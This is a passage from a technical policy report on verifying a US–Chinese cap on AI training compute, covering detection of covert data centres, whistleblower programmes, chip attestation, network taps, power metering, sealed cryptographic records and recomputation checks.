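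The effect of that extra time depends on the monthly chance of discovery. If that chance were a steady 5 per cent, the rival would catch a 100-day run about 16 per cent of the time and a one-year run 46 per cent of the time. These rates are illustrative, and there is little public research to base better ones on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, catalogues 28 mechanisms, including some for finding covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

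A deliberately concealed site can be considerably larger and still go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody can rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000. They also concede that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* reports a higher estimate for a secret project, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilization, that many chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two days. The research supports AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay the most powerful AI until 2040, and which the project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Because the estimate is for a hypothetical future, it is weak evidence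 of what either state could hide today, but it is a reason not to assume that hidden computing must be small.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But one scheme for doing this relies on verification hardware inside the data centres, which can't be installed at sites the rival state hasn't found, so the optimism is better founded for declared sites than for secret ones.

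### Evidence from people who know

Baker and colleagues give more weight to people than to satellite images, which they treat as a supplement. Three of their six verification layers use the workforce: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A human source can report what a building is for, which a satellite cannot, and such programmes need no new technology. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, adds that AI will make fabricated evidence more common, so reliable human sources will become more important for confirming intelligence collected by technical means.

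Baker and colleagues describe narrow whistleblower programmes in which staff would report breaches of the agreement through a non-public channel. Staff would have incentives to come forward and protection against suppression by their own state. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people take part in the cheating and how loyal they are.

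The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on the number of insiders. If each of 300 people has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 95 per cent. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26 per cent. If security vetting also cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, it falls to 3 per cent. A state would choose the members of a secret team for their loyalty and watch them closely, so even these figures may be too high.

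Classification also makes it harder to rely on staff to report undeclared chips. Telling a foreign government about a secret military site is normally a serious crime, so the agreement would need an exception that staff could still rely on years later, after a change of government. Many staff wouldn't know they had anything to report, because a technician at a secret site can see the chips but can't tell whether the state has included them in its declared total. Only a few officials may know both that the chips exist and that they were left out. The state could tell staff at each site whether their chips are in the declared total, but a cheating state could lie to them too.

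Interviews don't depend on anyone coming forward. Interviewers ask several people about the same events and look for contradictions, such as a delivery that appears in one account but not another. Baker and colleagues also consider better lie detection, but warn that it could be abused. A small team can agree on its story in advance, and the state can limit the questions or withhold the people who know most. Even an honest state would have reason to restrict interviews, because they would help the rival identify people it might try to recruit as spies. Construction workers and suppliers are probably better subjects than the scientists, because they know less about the model but do know how much equipment went into the building.

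### Combining the evidence

| Evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounts | Chips that disappear after entering the books | Chips that were never in the books |
| Satellite images | Construction and large cooling plant | Small or disguised sites, and how any site is used |
| Power records | Large, steady loads | The purpose of the load, and sites outside the records |
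| Customs and financial data | Large purchases | Old stock and purchases through intermediaries |
| Intercepted communications | Plans, orders and links between sites | Anything that stays off networks within the rival's reach |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach, including its purpose | Breaches by a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Facts known only to people the state withholds |

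Chip accounts and searches partly compensate for each other. Good accounts limit how many chips could be missing, so the rival knows how small a site it has to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if no new chips can go unaccounted for, the search for hidden sites is needed only when the agreement begins. But an error in the opening inventory remains until somebody finds the uncounted chips or they wear out.

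Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three methods each had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site, their combined chance would be 78 per cent. But a closed military base with its own power supply and a small cleared staff would hinder detection by satellites, power records and whistleblowers at once, so the combined chance could be little better than 40 per cent.

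## Hardware that attests how the chips were used

Even with a complete count of the chips, the rival would not know how they were used. In the running example, compliance depends on the chips' utilization, which nobody can see from outside the building. The declaring state's own logs are weak evidence because the state could have falsified them. With attestation, a device in the building signs a report on what hardware or software ran, or how much work it did, so the rival has to trust the device instead of the state.

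### From a key to a signed report

A report that could support a compute cap would take five steps:

1. During manufacture, the device receives a secret key, a long number that never leaves it. The maker issues a certificate that links a matching public key to that device.
2. Each time the device starts, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) of each layer of software before running it. It stores the hashes where later software cannot overwrite them. Engineers call this a measured start-up.
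3. While the device works, a counter adds up its operations in every number format. Nobody can reset the counter or turn it back.
4. The rival sends a fresh random number. The device signs a report containing that number, the stored hashes and the counter reading. The random number prevents the state from reusing an old report.
5. The rival checks the signature against the certificate and the hashes against a list of approved software. It then adds up the readings from all the chips.

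In the example, the average chip would report 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP after 100 days, and the 20,000 readings would total 6.9 × 10²⁵. That would be enough to prove the cruder claim about all the site's chips together. The rival would have to assume that any chip without a report had run at full speed, but about 5,950 chips could still fail to report before the site's possible total reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

Today's commercial chips have every feature needed except a signed count of their activity. Nvidia's H100 and its successors can produce a signed report that they are genuine and started in a protected mode with approved firmware (a device's built-in software). Nvidia built this mode for cloud customers who don't want a machine's operator to read their data, so it hides the workload that the rival wants measured. The chips have activity counters, which engineers use to tune their programs, but the attestation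 report leaves them out. A chip could therefore pass all of Nvidia's checks and still take part in a training run far above the cap.

Researchers with physical access to the machines have also defeated commercial attestation, and a state has unlimited physical access to its own data centre.

### Counting inside the chip

A chip maker could add the missing counter beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, where it would give the most direct measurement. But a counter that the chip's owner can't reset probably needs new hardware. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that lead times for AI hardware run to years. Chips already in service would have to do without the counter or be retired.

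Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would use a separate security chip to attest how an AI chip was used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that accompanies each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could support checkable claims about what the chip has done. It could also support claims about what the chip will do, because it could stop the chip from breaking a rule. A budget of 5 × 10²¹ operations per chip would limit the example site's 20,000 chips to 10²⁶ operations in total, so the state could keep them all and still claim that the site was unable to exceed the cap.

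This works only if the guarantee processors are sound. Aarne and Petrie would lock factory equipment to the approved design, post representatives of each bloc in the plants and distribute the finished devices at random, so that no buyer could count on receiving a faulty batch. Inspectors would also thoroughly test perhaps one device in a thousand. Aarne and Petrie calculate that this gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. To break the cap in the running example, a cheater would need about 5,950 devices that reported 40 per cent utilization while running at full speed. The same sampling would catch a batch that size 99.7 per cent of the time, if the tests always recognise a compromised device.

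But factory tests cannot detect what happens after delivery. The enclosure has to withstand tampering by a state that can work on it in private for years, with spare devices to practise on. Aarne and Petrie expect existing tamper protection to be insufficient for such high stakes, and note that physical defences are much harder to verify than software. Some building blocks exist, such as OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, but the flexHEG itself is a proposal. Chips made without it would need registration and separate oversight.

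### Watching from outside the chip

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. It doesn't count operations, and it is useful only if instructions to the chips and results from them physically have to travel over a tapped cable. If the declared work accounts for all the traffic, there is little room for a second training run whose results anyone could use. Taps therefore also address subgoal 2.A, that known data centres did no other large computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) sets out a schematic design for a tapping device with that aim.

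In Cankaya's version, the tap computes hashes of small groups of data packets and sends only the hashes to the rival. The state keeps the traffic so that a later check can compare samples of it with the declared work. Cankaya wants the evidence to identify every computation, arguing that a FLOP total is weak evidence of compliance with rules on how states use AI. If an agreement only capped compute, a military programme would have good reason to refuse such a detailed record.

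Taps are cheapest at the edge of the data centre, where all outside traffic passes through a few cables. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers 256 H100s serving a language model to users. They produce about 385,000 tokens a second, each taking up about 250 bytes once packaged for sending, which comes to 0.77 gigabits per second. At that rate, 200,000 chips would produce about 600 gigabits per second. Even with a hundred times that traffic, the equipment would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

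The calculation is for a site that answers users' questions. Training is harder to monitor because thousands of chips exchange data among themselves for weeks while little data enters or leaves the cluster. Cankaya's working paper concludes that monitoring training requires either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its internal links. The chips exchange so much data that only random sampling is practical. Many of the links inside a rack are also copper, and a simple optical splitter cannot copy their traffic. Cankaya expects copper taps to require help from component makers and at least a year of preparation before manufacture.

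In some tightly connected systems, a large run might never cross a tap. Google links more than 9,000 of its AI chips into one pod, and Cankaya says an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without crossing taps placed between pods. Even if these chips were no faster than an H100, 9,000 of them at full speed would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 129 days.

At a secret military site, the people who want to use a prohibited model may work in the same building as the racks, so taps on the cables leaving the building would miss their traffic. The tapped perimeter would have to enclose only the racks, with the staff's terminals outside it.

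Information can also slip past a tap in the timing of packets or in spare fields of their headers. An "active" tap counters this by rewriting the headers and re-sending the packets on its own schedule. Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second might still get through, and calls this rate the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps are enough. At that rate, smuggling out a model with 400 billion 8-bit weights would take about a thousand years. A cheater might still be able to use a hidden model where it is, because 100 bits per second is about 12 characters of text per second, enough to send it questions and read its answers.

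Power sensors are easier to install and are good at showing that chips are off, which the state in the example would have to prove if it chose to stop the site after day 57. They are much less useful while the chips are running. At about a kilowatt per chip, the site draws some 20 megawatts at full speed. To prove from energy alone that the site stayed under the cap, the state would have to keep its average draw below about 11.6 megawatts over the 100 days. An honest site at 40 per cent utilization could well draw more, because chips waiting for data still consume power. A safe limit would be even lower, because chips can do more operations per unit of energy at lower clock speeds. More frequent readings might reveal the rhythm of training, but they would also reveal the schedule, and the program built to detect that rhythm is untested on real measurements.

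Two other devices could limit what the chips can do. One slows the links between groups of chips, which Scher and Thiergart suggest as a restriction against split training runs. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from ordinary use. A state cannot put such limits on the cluster that does its declared training, but it could put them on its other chips, leaving the rival fewer chips to worry about.

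The other device wipes spare memory by filling it with random data, then requests samples of that data at short notice. If the correct samples come back fast enough, the memory cannot also be holding a second model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of racks, and hours for the disks. In a first test by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, wiping a single rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough space for 250 copies of a 400-billion-weight model.

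### Prototypes and prices

The most advanced public work on network taps is at the scale of single racks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and publishes its findings, including failures. The article gives no results from either project. Amodo has also built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays.

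A status report by Amodo, as summarised in *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for this kind of tap, covers 17 engineering workstreams, of which four were active, six had not started, seven were not on track and one was uncertain. These figures add up to 18, so at least one must be wrong, but most of the work is clearly late or has not started. *Fides* includes a demonstration in which a device slips one training step into each period of ordinary use. Spot checks have a 46 per cent chance of catching it in any one period and a better than 99 per cent chance over ten. The chips and their activity are simulated, so the result confirms the statistics but provides little evidence about real hardware.

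Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which explains AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-Chinese agreement, estimates that the technology could be ready in one to two years. Cankaya sets a design goal, not a forecast, of a system that states could deploy in weeks or months using parts already on the market. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarise AI Futures Project's proposal, estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

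The added costs are small for a single site. The 20,000 chips in the example would cost around $780 million at Cankaya's price of about $10 million for 256 H100s. Edge taps would add less than $80,000. Cankaya estimates that taps on the storage links would cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of a data centre's cost and taps on the links between chips 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or $4 million to $16 million in total here. Aarne and Petrie use an illustrative overhead for flexHEG security of 5 per cent, or about $39 million, rising to 10 per cent, or about $78 million, if two blocs each supply their own components. These figures exclude the guards and inspections that the equipment would need for as long as it ran.

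| Design | What it measures | Can it be retrofitted? | Readiness in 2026 | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions in the chip | Identity and firmware now; operations if makers add a counter | A secure counter probably needs new chips | Identity reports are on sale; signed operation counts are not | Each chip's workload over time |
| FlexHEG | Operations and other agreed properties; it can also block work | Mostly no | Proposal with some existing parts | Anything the added processor can read, if it has a backdoor |
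| Network taps | Traffic into and out of a group of chips | Yes on optical links; with difficulty on copper | Pilot on one rack | Volume and timing of traffic; its content if the tap is malicious |
| Power sensors | Energy use | Yes | Sensors are ordinary products; methods to interpret them are unproven | Schedule, outages and pace of work |

### Chips made by the other side

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, but its announcement contained no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control.

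The dispute matters for attestation even if the allegation was baseless. A chip that sends a foreign government signed reports on its owner's work comes close to what the regulator said it feared, and Nvidia had no way to prove its denial. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers made a malicious change to a chip by altering only the distribution of impurities in the silicon. The change was almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya says they failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

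The declaring state worries that a foreign device will leak its secrets or shut down its chips, as Beijing would if China trained on Nvidia chips. The rival worries that the device will sign false reports. Beijing would have this worry if the United States trained on Nvidia chips, because Washington could press an American company to issue keys for false reports. If the chips were Chinese, Washington would have the same worries about Beijing. A report that depends on the chip alone will therefore leave one side exposed, whichever country makes the chip.

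Aarne and Petrie see three ways to build trust in the hardware. First, states could scrutinise an existing design, but commercial products rarely have the security that a treaty needs. Second, they could design a new one together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to slip in a weakness. Such worries are not new, as observers have long speculated that the National Security Agency weakened two US encryption standards. Third, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

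In Cankaya's proposal, the rival supplies a tap that it trusts and the state doesn't, and the state checks everything that comes out of it, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust. A passive optical splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, copies the tap's output to the state. The state already has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Because light can also carry hidden signals in its timing or wavelength, the state passes the output through its own converter, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, sent at random or fixed intervals. The rival doesn't trust this converter, so a second splitter returns a copy of the converted signal to the rival's device, which compares it with what it sent.

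Both sides still have to inspect the splitters and other analogue parts, but these contain no logic that could hide a program. Inspecting them is far easier than certifying a processor with billions of transistors. This makes Cankaya's approach, which also suits existing hardware, the more promising of the two for states that already suspect each other's chips.

*Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* calls the taps a critical point of failure for both parties. A malicious device can still leak one bit each time it blocks an output by deliberately giving a wrong answer, and the two sides would need to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Nobody has yet shown how to build a disagreement alarm that would withstand a state's attacks. The scheme also relies on cameras, sensors or guards to keep people from rewiring the equipment. The cross-checks therefore replace trust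 in chips with trust in physical security, which the declaring state is normally responsible for at a secret site.

### Inside a classified building

Rules for classified buildings normally bar foreign electronics and any outgoing signal that the owner does not control. TEMPEST, the best-known set of such standards, limits accidental radio and electrical emissions from which an eavesdropper could reconstruct data.

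Functions built into the chip would cause the least disruption, since the chips are already in the building. The site could not contact a manufacturer's online checking service, but an officer could carry the rival's random number in and the signed report out. Although the report would be short, a compromised chip could hide a fragment of secret data in the signature, which looks like random characters and which the state cannot recompute unless it holds the key. The state may therefore prefer hashes of its own records, which it can recompute.

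FlexHEGs are the hardest to admit. Each of 20,000 devices would contain a processor that a foreign bloc helped to design, which would sit beside the weights and could stop the chip. In the version with two processors, either bloc could cause a shutdown by making its processor disagree. According to *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, a paper by the security vendor Eclypsium, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders that no foreign adversary be able to disable or modify, without authorization, a fielded system that American forces depend on. A treaty could authorize the shutdown function, and a training cluster may not count as a fielded system, but military planners would still have to consider that a rival might switch off their chips in a crisis.

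A network tap needs far fewer foreign devices, and they can stay at the perimeter of the racks, but they would read the programme's traffic unencrypted. Cankaya proposes controlling everything that enters and leaves the tap. Hashes go out over a fibre that the state also reads, and the tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Any requests the rival has to send into the building travel over a one-way link. Only the sending end has a laser, only the receiving end has a receiver, and the state watches for light travelling the wrong way. Sensors that look for forbidden radio or sound signals send the rival only an alarm.

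Classified networks already use similar hardware. Infodas, a German company, makes a network card built around a reprogrammable chip. The chip receives its final configuration in a secure facility after manufacture, which protects it against tampering at the chip factory. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO networks up to SECRET. But that approval covers a trusted supplier's product used by allies, and it does not show that a security agency would accept a tap from a country it is spying on.

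Cankaya's design leaves several practical questions open, including how to power the foreign devices without creating another path for leaks and where to put the rival's end of the link. How much leakage is tolerable also depends heavily on where it occurs. A hundred bits per second between the chips and their owner may be acceptable, because that limits what a cheater can do. But Cankaya treats even a few bits between the programme and the rival as potentially serious where the rival's programmable equipment handles weights or training data. The basic tap avoids some of that danger because its function is fixed and it only computes hashes.

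Power sensors suit the building best because a meter can sit on the supply line outside the secure rooms, and the state can check it against its own meter. Both sides could agree to release only a delayed monthly total, or only whether the load stayed below a set level. The rival could then confirm that the site was switched off when the state said it was. But for the months of training, the rival could not tell from the total whether utilization was 40 per cent or the 58 per cent that would break the cap.

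## Sealing the records and opening them in a dispute

Taps, counters and meters produce records that could show whether the site stayed under the cap. But the records contain secrets, so the state will keep them in its own building, where it could rewrite them once a dispute begins. A commitment prevents this. The state hands over a short fingerprint of each record as soon as the record is made, and the rival can later use it to check that an opened record is the original.

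### Fixing a record without showing it

Suppose one log entry is "chip 417, 3 March, 14:00 to 15:00, 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP", an hour's work at 40 per cent utilization. The state puts this text through a hash function to get a fixed-length fingerprint, usually 256 bits. The same text always gives the same fingerprint. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly recover the text from the fingerprint or find another text that gives the same one.

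A rival that knows the chip, the hour and the format could work out the reading from the hash alone by hashing every plausible reading and looking for a match. Three-digit readings leave about a thousand to try, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The state prevents this by adding a random 256-bit number to the entry before hashing it. The rival would then have to guess that number too, out of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. To open the entry, the state reveals the text and the random number, and the rival hashes them together to check that the result matches the original hash.

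The example site would produce 48 million such entries in 100 days, one for each chip and hour. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, lets a single commitment cover them all. With four entries, A to D, it works like this:

1. The state hashes each entry with its random number, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*.
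3. It hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get the root, and gives only the root to the rival.

To open C alone, the state reveals C, its random number, and the hashes *d* and *ab*. The rival computes *c*, then *cd*, then the root, and compares the result with the root it already holds. It learns nothing about the contents of A, B and D. A tree for 48 million entries has 26 levels, so opening any one entry takes 26 additional hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

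The state could hand over a new root every day. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, a 2019 proposal for nuclear declarations by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, suggests including a hash of the previous commitment in each new one, which binds the state to its whole history. The proposal also adds a random number from an outside source to each commitment, to prove that the state did not prepare it earlier.

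Hash functions can weaken with age. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. A state that could do this could prepare two versions of its log with the same hash, one showing a violation and one not, and open whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues propose combining two hash functions, one chosen by each side, which would prevent this as long as at least one of them is sound.

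A commitment stops the state from changing a record to fit a later accusation, but it doesn't make the record true. If the state seals a false reading, it will open the same false reading in a dispute.

### A sealed map of secret sites

The nuclear proposal uses a hash tree to seal a map. In talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, the United States wanted a complete list of sites, which North Korea had reason to regard as a target list. Philippe and colleagues would divide the country into 151,200 cells, each less than two kilometres across. North Korea would commit to an entry for every cell, either describing the site there or stating that there is none. It would at first hand over only the root of the tree. As the talks advanced, it would open the commitments one site at a time, and inspectors would visit each site.

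If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would open only that cell of its sealed declaration. A declared site could wait for its scheduled inspection, while an undeclared one would require a special inspection.

Other proposals use the same tools. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) suggests an escrow for warhead numbers. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would let a rival track warheads without intrusive inspections.

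A sealed map would suit a state that refuses to list its military data centres. An equally fine grid over a rectangle enclosing China would have about eight million cells, and each could hold a commitment to the number of AI chips there. If the rival's satellites found an unexplained building, the state could show whether its declared total included that building. The rival could then tell a permitted secret site from a prohibited one. But each honest answer about a real site would also confirm a target, so the agreement would need to strictly limit how many such questions the rival could ask.

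An inspector can check an opened entry in a nuclear record by visiting the site and counting warheads, but checking an entry in a training log requires redoing the computation, because a computation that ended months ago can't be observed.

### From a challenge to a verdict

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) brought this kind of check into arms control, building on Proof of Learning, a 2021 method for proving who trained a model. In this design, firmware on each chip copies the weights held in its memory at random moments and records a hash of the copy. The state keeps a transcript of the run and gives the rival only hashes of it. The transcript contains the training data in order, the settings and copies of the full weights at intervals. Later, the state opens it inside a cluster that both sides trust. Examiners pick pairs of neighbouring weight copies, repeat the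 training between them and see whether they get approximately the same weights.

Shavit calculated that this would require few inspections for large runs. With a threshold of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the cap in the example, inspecting 60 out of 100,000 chips each year would give a 90 per cent chance of finding one with an incriminating snapshot. This applies only to runs at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold is not evidence of a violation.

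Shavit left open the problem of a forged transcript that ends at the same weights as the real run. Researchers had already published forgeries that fooled the original Proof of Learning, and a state could put more computing into the forgery than into the training. Committing to the data and settings before the run starts makes forgery much harder, because the state doesn't yet know which weights the forged transcript would have to produce. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates data as it trains, so the state cannot commit to all of it in advance.

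Later designs keep Shavit's separation between sealing records and examining them, but replace the parts that require trust in a chip's firmware. In the working paper whose network taps the previous section described, Cankaya traces a record through six steps:

1. **Capture.** Both sides receive the tap's hashes, and the state adds a manifest, a list of what it claims each stretch of traffic was.
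2. **Challenge.** The rival picks hashes at random and sends the list into the site over a one-way link.
3. **Opening.** The state copies the matching records into a secure evaluation room, with the settings needed to repeat the work.
4. **Matching.** Computers in the room hash the records and compare the results with the rival's list.
5. **Re-computation.** The computers repeat the work and compare their result with the recorded one.
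6. **Verdict.** The computers compare their findings and release a verdict only if they agree. If all is well, the verdict may consist of nothing but the challenged hashes. Otherwise it points to the hashes of the suspicious records.

The room contains at least three small clusters from separate supply chains, with one trusted by the state, one by the rival, and one by a third party. The clusters could fit into as few as three racks. A small, simple computer sends the AI chips only the inputs and withholds the recorded result, so a corrupted chip cannot just return the expected answer. Neither side therefore has to trust the AI chips in its own cluster.

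Nuclear arms control has a precedent for such rooms in CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed. Analysing those readings takes only simple hardware, but this room has to run a large AI model on complex hardware, which an attacker can compromise in many more ways.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes examining the records in a neutral data centre that the states would build, maintain and secure together, and where neither could read the other's data. The declaring state would send its records there encrypted, and the rival could send secret tests to run on them. Nobody has built such a centre, and the initiative lists a realistic plan for one among its research priorities.

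For a secret military run, using a room inside the site brings the rival's computers into a classified building, while using a neutral centre requires the secrets to leave. Cankaya rules out letting them leave, even encrypted. A security service would probably agree, because a rival that copied the encrypted data could keep trying to break it for decades. As a compromise for armed forces, the Oxford Martin initiative suggests studying data centres in containers, which a state could move to undisclosed locations after inspection.

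Secret tests are also a poor fit for a military programme. They help against forgery, because a cheater can't prepare for a test it doesn't know, but a rival could also use them to search the data for intelligence. Checking a compute cap takes only re-computation and arithmetic, so the state could insist that the room run only programs that both sides have read and signed.

### How many records to check

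The formula for spot checks on chips works for records too. If a fraction *p* of them is false, *n* random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks detect a misreporting rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent probability, and 3,000 checks do the same for a rate of 0.1 per cent. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

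In the running example, the declared run used 40 per cent of the site's capacity, and the cap corresponds to 58 per cent. To break the cap by secretly training the declared model further, the state would need undeclared work equal to about 18 per cent of capacity. If the two sides divide the site's chip-time into equal segments, no segment can hold more work than its chips can do at full speed, so at least 18 per cent of the segments must contain undeclared work. Twenty random checks would hit at least one of them with 98 per cent probability. Training a second model from scratch up to the cap would take 58 per cent of capacity, and five checks would be enough to catch it.

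These figures depend above all on every chip being in the log. About 3,570 chips running at full speed could do all the undeclared work, and if they had no records, no number of checks on the other chips would expose them.

The figures also assume that a check always recognises a false record. If it did so only half the time, 20 checks would have an 85 per cent chance of catching the cheating, and the room would need 42 checks to get back to 98 per cent. A cheater could also spread the extra work evenly over all segments. Every check would then hit an affected segment, but would have to detect that the chips did 45 per cent more work than the record shows. If a cheater found a forgery that the check never recognises, checking more segments would not help.

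Finally, the state must not be able to predict the sample. It must hand over its commitments before the sample is drawn, and the draw must use a random source that neither side controls. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for missile silos, in which publicly available random number generators select the silos a state must show to be empty.

Finding much smaller violations takes far more checks. The draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is 0.06 per cent of the site's capacity, and finding that much undeclared work with 95 per cent probability would take about 5,200 decisive checks.

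The length of a segment determines how long a check takes. All the chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so the simplest unit to repeat is a short stretch of the whole site's work. If each cluster in the room had 100 chips as efficient as the site's, repeating one minute would take 200 minutes, and 20 checks would take just under three days. With hour-long segments, 20 checks would take more than five months.

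Short segments create a storage problem because every check has to start from a saved copy of the weights. Shavit notes that each copy may take terabytes. At 5 terabytes a copy, saving one every minute for 100 days would fill 720 petabytes, and saving one every hour would fill 12 petabytes. If the state can repeat its own training exactly, it can save a copy every hour and only a hash every minute. When the rival picks a minute, the state recreates the weights from the last copy saved before it and shows that they match the hash.

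### Doing the computation again

Exact repetition is hard because AI chips round every intermediate result, so the order of additions can change the result. With three-digit rounding, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same model, given the same question 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers even with random choice switched off.

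Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation comes from changes in the order in which chips add numbers, not from randomness. The order changes with the software and with the number of requests handled together (the batch size). Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size all stayed fixed. Two physical chips of the same type also gave identical results. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

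The room does not even need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. It exactly reproduced the intermediate results of a model with 4 billion weights, except for short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's software uses methods Cankaya had not decoded. The example's model has a hundred times as many weights, and Cankaya did not optimise the program for speed.

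Real systems may need longer records. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many more details to save, including driver versions, the order of requests and the contents of temporary memory. According to the paper, even these don't guarantee an exact match, but they make the cause of a mismatch easier to find. A state could avoid much of the difficulty by using whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results across different hardware with this method, but only for running models, not training them.

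Under a cap, the rival also needs to know that the chips did nothing besides the declared work. Timing gives one clue. If work declared to take a minute takes 40 seconds when rerun on identical hardware, 20 seconds are unexplained. But a cheater could declare slow software and secretly run a faster version, or add undeclared examples to a batch. Both tricks can change the order in which the chips add numbers, so an exact comparison of the results may expose them.

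A looser comparison would probably miss extra examples. When Cankaya repeated work from one type of chip on another without imitating the first chip's rounding, Cankaya could detect a change of number format from the differences, but not a change of batch size. Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates small numerical differences, and more than 98 per cent of the tokens match when both sides use the same random seed. It is very good at detecting that the wrong model was run, but it was not designed to detect additional work run alongside the right one.

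Even exact comparison can miss extra examples in a batch. Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected the result when a model read texts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Training also processes long texts in parallel, so extra examples might not change the result there either. The rival would then have to rely on timing and on traffic that the declared work can't explain.

Cankaya did not test training. In training, the chips also have to calculate corrections to the weights, and common software for this step sometimes adds numbers in the order they arrive. Two honest runs can then diverge, which is why Shavit settled for an approximate match. Software that fixes the order exists, and Cankaya says that leading developers already prefer it. The state would have to choose it before the run, because nobody can exactly repeat a run whose order of additions was left to chance. In reinforcement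 learning, the model's attempts at a task are ordinary inference, so the results for inference should apply to that part of the computation.

### Proofs that need no room

A zero-knowledge proof would let the state convince the rival that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the programme's private data or putting it on the rival's computers. Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback until they require less computation.

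The time a proof takes depends heavily on what the state has to prove. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, a pass the chip can run in under a second. Karvonen and colleagues call such proofs impractical and cite an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya would instead prove one pass over the finished text, which would take about 803 seconds. Ten chips could then produce about 1,100 proofs a day, enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 0.28 per cent of the recorded answers were false.

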